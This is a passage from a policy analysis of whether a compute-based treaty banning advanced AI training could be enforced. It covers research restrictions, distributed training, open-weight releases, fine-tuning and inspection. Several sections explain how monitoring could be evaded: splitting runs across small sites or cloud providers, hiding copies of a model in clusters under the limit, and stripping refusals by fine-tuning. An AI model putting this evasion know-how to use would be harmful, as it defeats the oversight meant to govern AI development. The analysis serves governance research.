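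Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for making an exception. First, steady progress would reduce the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year, making the thresholds less effective. Second, a single invention could reduce it much faster. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Third, researchers might find an approach to AI that needs few chips, which would make the agreement fail.

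Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing people who used to work on restricted topics, keeping track of where they were employed, and placing auditors in organisations that looked risky. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* version, governments would also track these people's whereabouts, and a note to it suggests that deliberately trying to build superintelligence might count as a crime against humanity. If inspectors at a monitored training run found a method that wasn't on the approved list, that would be evidence of forbidden research.

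The number of people governments would have to watch depends on which groups they include. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, and say that people in the field commonly believe only hundreds are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Perhaps a million work at the relevant hardware companies, and millions more have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Watching everyone with that basic knowledge would amount to policing a profession, but watching the technical staff at the top companies is about as hard as watching nuclear scientists. Scher and colleagues cite a programme that kept former Soviet weapons researchers in peaceful jobs after the Cold War.

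Having to restrict research considerably weakens the argument for a ban. Compute was attractive because it is physical, while algorithms and know-how are not. A ban that depends on restricting research has to control them anyway, and one person can work on an idea without any equipment that an inspector might notice. The precedents that Scher and colleagues list include the American export rules that held back private use of cryptography until 1996. Kapoor and Narayanan treat the collapse of those rules as a warning. Scher and colleagues also list an American law that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone creates it, but courts have never clearly ruled on whether that law is constitutional.

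The intangibility objection still has only some force, because research restrictions only have to slow progress, and chip limits would help them do it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a University of Chicago review which found that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If so, a researcher with only 16 chips could not easily prove a major new method. But in the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the transformer's sixfold advantage already showed at 10^15 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in a few seconds. A small secret laboratory could have noticed the advantage and left someone with more chips to test it at larger scales.

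If the restrictions blocked three-quarters of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold drop in the compute needed for a given capability would take about eight years instead of two at an underlying rate of threefold a year. At tenfold a year, it would take four years instead of one. Either would give governments much more time to adjust the thresholds, though they would still have to lower them several times during a halt lasting decades. Blocking only a quarter of progress would lengthen the intervals by a third, which seems a small gain for monitoring thousands of people. Nobody has estimated what share a real government could block, and the case that the agreement could last more than a few years depends heavily on that share.

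### If AI does the research

Automated research would make the compute needed for a given capability fall even faster. Economists who model it usually ask how much software efficiency improves when total research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each improvement lets the same chips run enough additional AI researchers to produce a bigger one, and progress accelerates. According to Ho, estimates of this return are very uncertain and fall on both sides of that threshold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that if progress can accelerate this way, hardware constraints would be "irrelevant" to how quickly AI became extremely powerful.

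Ho is more sceptical. Many of the analyses assume that software improves threefold a year, and using his estimate of tenfold makes a runaway loop look more likely. But they also attribute the gains to research effort, when much of the improvement may have come from scaling up a few methods with more compute. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips could not repeat that. On balance he leans against an explosion, but he gives about a 15% chance that, if AI research is automated, software would improve 100,000-fold in a year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10^24 FLOP in January would take 10^19 a year later. A single H100 could do that in about eight hours, so neither the cluster limit nor a register of chips would stop it.

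AI had not automated AI research by the autumn of 2026. In October, Epoch AI's answer to whether it could was "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". There are signs, though, that AI is helping with the work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

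Automating AI research would also change what inspectors have to watch. They can monitor human researchers through interviews and employment records. An automated researcher is a copy of a model running on chips, so inspectors could find the building where it worked. They would then have to distinguish a model designing a better training method from one fixing a customer's software, on the same chips and often in the same programming language. Scher and colleagues drafted the agreement on the assumption that governments would sign it before inspectors had to do this.

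## Training spread over many sites

As algorithms improve, a forbidden training run needs fewer chips. Researchers are also finding ways to split one run among distant groups of chips. If a developer could train a model on chips in twenty towns, no single site would have to be big enough to spot in satellite images.

### Why developers train in one building

A leading model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, and one chip would take centuries to train it. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips, which must keep passing results to one another. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how steeply these exchanges slow with distance. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, servers in the same building exchange tens, and a home internet connection carries a few hundredths of a gigabyte.

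The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which several copies of the model train on different data. Each copy processes a batch and calculates a gradient, the full set of adjustments to the weights. The chips average the gradients, and every copy makes the same change. No copy can start the next step until it has the average.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, over home internet connections. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange of data would take about eight days. With one exchange at each of the run's roughly 235,000 steps, training would take about 5,000 years.

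Because the chips in a training run work in step, one broken chip can stop all the others. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A company can recover from these fairly quickly if it owns all the machines and keeps spares nearby.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each site train alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. One round goes like this:

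1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data. Chips within a site still exchange gradients at every step, but the sites send each other nothing.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from θ, which shows how far its copy has moved.
4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update θ. Every site then starts the next round from the updated weights.

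With M sites, where θ_m stands for the weights at site m after its H steps, the average difference is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

In the simplest version, the new θ is θ − Δ. Suppose there are two sites and one weight starts at 0.50. If it ends the round at 0.44 at one site and 0.48 at the other, the differences are 0.06 and 0.02, their average is 0.04, and the new weight is 0.46. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which produces better models than plain averaging.

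The sites communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, so the traffic between them falls by a factor of H. The original researchers raised H to 500 with a small loss of quality. Developers can reduce the traffic further by sending each number less precisely, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. A later version sends the weights a piece at a time while training continues, so the chips seldom have to wait.

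Training across many sites wastes some of the work, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and averaging them then loses some of what they learned. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one in a single data center.

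Newer results from Google are better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets sites run at different speeds, so that the rest carry on when one fails. With eight groups of chips, the method matched ordinary training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. These models are small, but the method compared better with ordinary training as models grew.

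### One developer or many volunteers

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, think policymakers often confuse two different kinds of project that use the same techniques. They define distributed training as a run that one organisation coordinates across sites that are far apart, and decentralised training as one that uses hardware contributed by a community, with no central body in charge.

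Large companies turn to distributed training mainly because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place. The start-ups behind decentralised training want to build models that compete with those companies' products, and by mid-2025 they had raised about $145 million.

No project was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and the runs since then also have central points. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, runs a program that controls which machines can join. Covenant AI let anyone join its run, but a validator chose whose work to include in each round, and contributors exchanged files through storage from the internet company Cloudflare. A regulator could at least start with these companies.

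### What developers have declared

Several leading developers already train across sites. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, though the companies haven't published the distances. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* adds that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a model of 340 billion weights between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

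Google has disclosed a test of Decoupled DiLoCo that covered longer distances but was smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centers can get from existing internet connections. The run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional methods over the same distances.

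The decentralised runs use far less compute. Training them takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each token (piece of text) in the training data, about two to process the token and about four to calculate the gradient. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights and 1.1 trillion training tokens, therefore took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP | How many times more Grok-3 used |
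|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 7,700 |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,600 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 18,000 |

INTELLECT-1 was trained on up to 112 H100 chips across several continents. Its sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes exchanging results. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that needed only 70 seconds of exchange for every 20 minutes of training, although its model was seven times larger. About 17 contributors took part in an average round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 data center chips. Lidin and colleagues call the run the largest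 of its kind.

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, an older model that Meta trained in a single data center and released in 2023. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a widely used test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, and 80.6% on a test of common-sense reasoning, against 84.3%. Meta used almost twice as much text, but the two models also differed in their data and training recipes, so these scores are weak evidence of how much spreading the run over many sites hurt performance. Covenant-72B did much better than INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, which scored 32.7% and 24.2% on the knowledge test.

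Pluralis-8B is much smaller than Covenant-72B but was trained on less powerful hardware. Contributors supplied 330 machines over 40 days, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. Each contributor held only one section of the model. The run did 63% as much training per unit of computing power as H100s in a data center would have done.

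In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) train each section of a model separately, against its own target. Their tests used small models and ran mostly on a single machine, so it is too early to say whether the method works at scale.

Post-training is easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating practice answers, which separate machines can do with little communication. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed worse than the model it started from, though nobody knows whether the decentralised method caused this. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

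### How large spread-out runs could become

One rich developer could probably train a frontier model across many sites. Epoch AI sketched a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about a hundred times larger than Grok 4's, across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would sit near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and together they would use 10 gigawatts. The sites would exchange gradients at every step, without needing DiLoCo, over 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre-optic cable. This would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers and at most 5% to the training time.

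Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power. Spreading a training run over many sites makes the engineering harder, adds points of failure, and requires permits from many local authorities. A future training method might also need faster links than the connections between sites could provide.

Volunteer networks are much further from the frontier, although they have grown faster. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had increased about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, because it isn't clear where the chips would come from.

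It looked at two precedents:

- Folding@home, a project in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would reach about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training are very different kinds of computing, so this is only a rough guide.
- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI would buy a data center of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin owners get paid, so the comparison assumes that contributors to AI training would too.

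For a ban, how close decentralised training runs are to the legal limit matters more than how close they are to the frontier. Training Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI agreement's prohibition begins. If decentralised runs had kept growing twentyfold a year, one would have exceeded that limit about three months later. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is about 200 times Covenant-72B's total, and a network the size of Folding@home at its peak would need about 16 months to reach it, even if spreading the work caused no loss of efficiency.

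Consumer graphics cards alone are much less of a threat for now. A network training at the pace of Pluralis-8B would need more than four years to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than 400 years to reach 10^26.

### What inspectors lose

If training can be spread over many sites, the clearest loss is the ability to find a run by the size and power use of its building. Scher and Thiergart imagined a government that divided 100,000 H100s among 20 sites, a plan that depended on training working well across them. Google's results make that more plausible than it was when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, although Google's model was far smaller than one that would need 100,000 chips.

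The importance of distributed training depends on the limit. A 44-megawatt cluster, enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, has a real chance of being detected, and splitting it up removes that chance. Satellites would probably miss a run of 10^24 FLOP even at a single site. At that level, spreading a run mainly threatens the MIRI agreement's 16-chip limit, which was set on the assumption that each cluster trains alone. The agreement counts cooperating chips as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover the cooperation. Rahman's simulation study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concluded that distributed training can undercut per-cluster limits, and recommended countermeasures such as chip tracking, memory limits and whistleblowing.

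Low-communication training also makes slowing the connections inside declared data centers less effective. The proposed cap is one gigabyte (eight gigabits) per second, and Google needed only two to five gigabits per second to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions. A model the size of Llama 3.1-405B has about 34 times as many weights to exchange, so the cap would still hinder the largest runs, but a treaty would probably need a stricter one.

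Cloud companies' records also become less useful, because each company can see how many chip-hours a customer has bought from it but not what the customer bought elsewhere. Kryś and colleagues warn that developers could stay under a compute threshold by dividing a run among several providers, and think this would be hard to detect unless the providers shared information. Ansari adds that software for recognising training jobs is less accurate when a job is spread across providers.

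Stopping a run may also become harder. Training on an ordinary cluster halts when part of the cluster fails, so inspectors could stop a forbidden run by unplugging a few machines. Training with Decoupled DiLoCo or Agora continues when machines drop out, so the emergency plans in Miotti's treaty would have to include shutting down most of the sites or whatever coordinates them.

### What inspectors keep

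Spreading a training run over many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. If eight sites lose a third of their compute, as Epoch AI estimated, a run that takes 37,000 H100s in one building would take about 55,000 to produce an equally good model in the same time. If Google's better results hold at larger scale, the number would stay near 37,000. Scher and Thiergart's case for tracking chips instead of buildings therefore still holds, since a register that begins at the factory would work equally well whether the missing chips were in one warehouse or fifty.

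Kryś and colleagues likewise expect export controls to stay relevant, because low-communication training changes where chips can work but not how many a developer needs. They suggest that controls could also cover memory speed and the equipment that connects chips inside a server. DiLoCo reduces the need for fast links between sites, but training within each site still needs them.

Registering chips at the factory leaves two gaps when training is spread over many sites. The register would miss chips that disappeared before it began, and these become easier to use because their holder no longer has to gather them in one place. It would also miss gaming cards if it covered only data center hardware. The Pluralis-8B run showed that such cards can contribute to training a language model, though the results are modest so far. Mueller describes AI as the product of a whole network of computing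 devices, which fits a run like this much better than it fits Grok-3.

Volunteer runs have to recruit, which would help inspectors. Pluralis published its code and a public dashboard, and Covenant AI coordinated its run on a public blockchain, where its researchers could count at least 70 participants. An inspector could find such a project as easily as a volunteer could, and could join it. Governments would therefore probably learn of a large volunteer run early, but might have trouble stopping it if its members lived in countries outside the treaty. A single developer with several secret sites would be harder to find because it does not need to recruit strangers. Once inspectors found it, though, governments would have one organisation to hold responsible.

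### The price of watching small sites

Inspectors would have to watch many more places to catch a training run spread over small sites. If owners divided the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 into sites of 10,000, there would be about 2,000 sites, compared with about 200,000 if each site held 100.

If a training run might be spread over many sites, inspectors would also need to know what each site exchanges with the others, because that determines whether a site with 200 chips is harmless. They would have to see network records, customers' identities or reports from every cloud provider a customer uses, all of which are much more sensitive than a count of the machines.

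Moving small owners' chips into bigger facilities, as the MIRI agreement allows, would reduce the number of sites. The alternative is to set the limit high enough that small sites can't reach it together. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training limits which models regulators can oversee if they rely on finding large data centers, and expects decentralised training networks to keep growing for three to six years. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is still well above the compute used in any declared volunteer run, but 10^24 is only about twice that of the largest.

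## Models that have already been trained

The checks described so far all apply to training a model. Chips matter much less afterwards, because a finished model is a file of weights that can be run on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. The French company Mistral trained its Large 4 model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. Anyone who downloads a compressed copy can run it on four chips of the same generation.

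Models that have already been trained are the weakest point in the case for a ban based on compute. If a treaty took effect tomorrow, many capable models would already be on people's disks, and a register of chips would not show who had copies.

### How few chips it takes to run a model

A chip can run a model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in its memory, or in the combined memory of several linked chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs 13 H100s just to hold the weights. It also needs some working memory for the text it is processing.

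Mistral's Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion weights, so at one byte each it needs 14 H100s. Mistral released the weights on 29 October 2026 through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). The MIRI agreement would let anyone keep an undeclared cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalents with 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H100s would hold Large 4 and leave about 230 gigabytes for working memory.

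Only about 52 billion of the weights take part in producing any one token. The model consists of many specialised parts, called experts, and uses a few at a time. All of them still have to be in memory, since the next token may need different ones. The amount of memory the model needs therefore determines how many chips a user needs, and developers reduce it by storing each weight less precisely. The first three sizes in this table come from Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) and the last from Lautier.

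| Version of Large 4 | Size of the weights | H100s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight, from Mistral | About 1,050 GB | 14 |
| About half a byte, from Mistral | About 610 GB | 8 |
| About two bits, from outside developers | About 298 GB | 4 |
| About one bit, from outside developers | About 233 GB | 3 |

Mistral recommends four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips for the half-byte version. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so four of them count as about nine H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues say that governments might have to lower the MIRI limit from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, but eight H100s would still hold the half-byte version with 30 gigabytes to spare.

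The smaller versions don't need data center chips. Staff at Hugging Face ran Large 4 on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. At that speed, writing a million tokens would take more than 18 hours, so the computer is a poor substitute for a data center. A register that covered only AI chips would not include it. The 16 to 32 gigabytes of main memory in an ordinary gaming computer is much too little to run these versions. Lautier found no public measurement of how much ability the most compressed versions lose.

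Sixteen H100s would be far faster. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active weight, or roughly 10^11 FLOP for Large 4. At the rate MIRI assumes for training, 16 H100s could in theory generate about 150,000 tokens a second. Real systems are much slower, but even at 1% of the theoretical speed the chips would generate 1,500 tokens a second, the same rate as a hundred of the Apple computers.

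Large 4 is one of many such models. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also has about a trillion weights, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is above the MIRI agreement's ban threshold, which DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120B also exceed. But anyone with a copy of these models and a few chips could keep using them.

### How far public models trail the best ones

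The danger from released weights depends on how capable the models are. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it estimated the lag at three months, or 7 points.

A lag in months measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score, not how much better the best closed model is now. According to *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index in June 2026, a score that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model in June scored 60.

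The public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis whose contributors run a benchmark called WeirdML, compared public with private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The true lag would then be nearer eight months than four. The analysis warns that its data are imperfect, and that private testers often run Chinese models through outside companies, which may serve degraded versions and so exaggerate the gap.

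The lag also differs by skill. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyberattack and defence tasks in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. A single figure for overall capability is therefore a poor guide to any particular danger, and none of these figures measures how long it would be before the public had a model that could help make a pathogen.

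The estimated lags between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones are all short compared with the time governments take to negotiate a treaty. By Epoch AI's estimate of cyber capabilities, the best model anyone could download in October 2026 was about as good as the best closed model of the previous spring.

Some models that have already been trained can do some harm. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the fix appears in the public source code before users receive the update, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did so for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

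That cost will probably fall. Epoch AI estimated in September that the price of AI drops thirteenfold each year. If that rate applied to this task, the same attack would cost less than $80 a year later. The hardware requirement is falling too. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. A ban on new training might slow both trends, but today's models would stay as cheap to run as they are now, and existing chips would keep running them.

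### Improving a finished model

People who download weights can also change them. In fine-tuning, a developer continues a model's training on a small set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. The model already has most of the knowledge it needs, so this takes little compute.

Fine-tuning Large 4 on a billion tokens, as much text as several thousand books, would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, at six FLOP per active weight for each token. That is a thirtieth of the level at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI agreement. Sixteen H100s could finish the run in five or six hours.

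Memory makes this harder than the arithmetic suggests. Adjusting every weight requires storing a gradient for each one, and usually some running totals. These would take several times the memory of the weights and would not fit in 16 H100s. Developers avoid this problem by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, or they can start from a smaller model.

Fine-tuning can remove safeguards as well as add skills. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models. But the refusals depend on the weights, so anyone who can retrain the model can remove them. Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

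Larger amounts of post-training can add a good deal of ability. Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning between previewing Large 4 in early October and releasing its weights. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming through typed commands, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral reported the first figure itself, and such tests are easy to prepare for, so the gain in general usefulness may be smaller.

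Mistral's improvement should not be counted as a low-compute gain. The MIRI agreement would cap post-training at 10^23 FLOP, about what 56 H100s can do in three weeks. If Mistral used even a tenth of its 3,800 chips, it exceeded that cap many times over. The cap would probably have blocked most of the improvement, if inspectors could enforce it.

Sixteen undeclared H100s would need two years to reach the ban threshold for training a new model, but only 73 days to reach the one for post-training an existing model. The agreement's limit on undeclared clusters is therefore about ten times weaker against someone who starts from a downloaded model.

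The other method that takes little compute is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. At 1,500 tokens a second, 16 H100s running Large 4 would generate a billion tokens of examples in about eight days. Training a model with ten billion weights on those examples would then take one H100 less than a day.

Kryś and colleagues list distillation as one of the main ways capabilities spread. It mostly helps developers who are behind, since the smaller model seldom does much better than the one it copies. Under a ban, released models would therefore let developers train more capable models within the computing limit, but would not by themselves produce something far beyond existing models.

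Users can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights, by writing better instructions, connecting it to other software or letting it work for longer. The MIRI agreement restricts training methods, and its definition excludes methods such as prompting that don't alter a model.

### Stopping the next generation

Supporters of a ban can accept all this and answer that stopping new training would still prevent a more capable generation of models. That is true, since releasing Large 4 did not reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a model ten times as costly to train. But if governments stopped all large training runs and all further releases, the public would still have models roughly as capable as those the leading companies had some months before, plus whatever people could add through fine-tuning.

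Released models make forbidden training somewhat easier. They can write training examples and help programmers debug the code for a training run. A country that wanted to cheat could also start from a public model instead of from scratch.

The value of stopping the next generation of models depends on the harm the ban is meant to prevent. A ban on new training could still achieve most of its purpose if the worry is superintelligence, because today's public models are not superintelligent. If the worry is that criminals will use AI to break into computers, the models that can help them are already public. A ban would still help by keeping better models from them, but the attacks Epoch AI demonstrated would remain possible. Defenders have the same models, and the remedy in the Firefox case, shipping updates sooner after publishing the fix, does not involve controlling chips.

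Only a few companies still hold the weights of closed models, but a thief who copied them would eliminate the lag at once. Scher and Thiergart list better protection against weight theft among the measures that governments must begin early. A ban that froze training but left the best existing weights poorly guarded would give spies more reason to steal them, because nobody could legally train a replacement.

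### Large-scale use

A second answer is that running a model for large numbers of people still takes many specialised chips. These cost more than most organisations can afford and usually sit in central data centers, where governments can step in. Kryś and colleagues therefore argue that releasing a model's weights openly is not the same as spreading its capability widely.

A service for the public would need enough chips to be detectable. Suppose a company gives 100 million people 10,000 tokens a day each. At 1,500 tokens a second for every 16 H100s, it would need about 120,000 H100s. A well-run service would get much more out of each chip, but even at ten times that speed it would need 12,000. A cluster of that size can be found from satellite images and power records, and the company's customers, advertising and bills would also be evidence of the service. The licence for Large 4 also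 requires anyone offering the model as a service to get separate permission from Mistral, so Mistral would know who its large commercial users are.

Many copies of a trained model working in secret are harder to catch. Ten thousand copies of Large 4, each writing 15 tokens a second, would need about 1,600 H100s on the same assumption of slow inference and would draw about two megawatts. Satellites could not reliably pick out a site that small, but the copies might still matter if they were good at finding software flaws or designing better algorithms.

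Such a workforce is also easier to split up than a training run, because copies working on separate tasks hardly need to communicate. The 1,600 chips could sit in a hundred small offices in clusters of 16, each under the MIRI limit, and inspectors would find it hard to show that the offices were working together. Kryś and colleagues add that developers are working on ways to run models across volunteers' machines, with no central operator whom a government could order to stop.

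A limit on large deployments would therefore cover commercial services and the biggest secret projects, but not someone who needs only one answer, such as a working attack on a browser.

### Halting before a dangerous model exists

Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt must come before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control inference as well as training. Checking whether somebody is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, because, as Scher and Thiergart explain, inspectors have to know about every copy of a model to monitor its use.

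A model that could do AI research would be worse still, since it might help developers get round the restrictions on hardware. Scher and colleagues also argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so governments should stop AI development well before they expect one.

AI companies already monitor inference on their own servers, for example to detect customers who are trying to make biological weapons. MIRI thinks it is unclear how complete this monitoring is and whether it would work on more capable models. The company that trained a model cannot monitor copies that people have downloaded, because it never sees those conversations.

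The argument is strongest for open-weight models. For closed models, there may be a period after a company trains a dangerous model and before copies are everywhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a well-guarded data center and monitoring it closely. A government that discovered the danger during this period could still lock up the weights or delete them.

A halt might still work after a company has trained a dangerous model but before it releases it, though with much less room for error than the halt MIRI proposes. The developer would have to recognise the danger before release, its security would have to keep out professional spies, and other companies would have to stop before they reached the same level. This stage would be short, since at present rates other companies would take only months to catch up.

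The main objection to halting early is political, because governments would have to act when the evidence of danger was weakest. Waiting for clearer evidence would make agreement easier, but that evidence might come from a model already on thousands of computers. People have good reason to wait if they expect the dangers to appear gradually, in models that do limited harm first, but not if they expect an abrupt jump in ability.

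Whether it is already too late for a halt again depends on the harm. In August 2025, MIRI judged that merely running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence closer. That may no longer hold, because the public models of late 2026 are considerably better. Epoch AI's result suggests that it is already too late for a halt to keep the ability to attack ordinary software out of public hands.

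### Which bans survive a release

A ban on new training runs can still be enforced, because a developer needs the chips. It becomes less valuable with each model release, because it freezes public AI at a higher level. A ban on further training of existing models can be enforced only in part. Inspectors could stop a company from repeating Mistral's three weeks of reinforcement learning with thousands of chips, but they could not stop somebody with 16 chips from fine-tuning a downloaded model.

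Governments could still forbid very large deployments, enforcing the rule through the same data centers, cloud companies and sales records they would use to limit training. The limit would have to apply to the total number of chips one operator controls, because a limit on each cluster would do little to restrict copies of a model that work separately.

A ban on possessing a model can't be fully enforced once its weights have been released. The half-byte version of Large 4 fits on a portable hard drive, and no inspector could show that every copy was gone. Scher and colleagues concede that preventing people from using openly released models isn't feasible. Miotti's draft treaty, which would prohibit possessing models above its threshold, could still work for a model whose developer holds the only copies. For released models, it could make websites remove the files and law-abiding companies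 stop using them, which would deter casual users but not criminals or foreign intelligence services.

A ban based on computing power could not stop small-scale private use either. A government could try to register every computer with enough memory to run such a model, but as models of a given ability get smaller, the register would soon include ordinary home computers, which MIRI says it would be wrong to monitor.

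A government that starts counting chips late may later find the ones it missed, but it can never recall model weights once they have been released. A government that thinks it may one day want a ban therefore has a reason to restrict the release of the most capable weights before it decides anything about chips, although researchers and defenders would lose the use of those models in the meantime.
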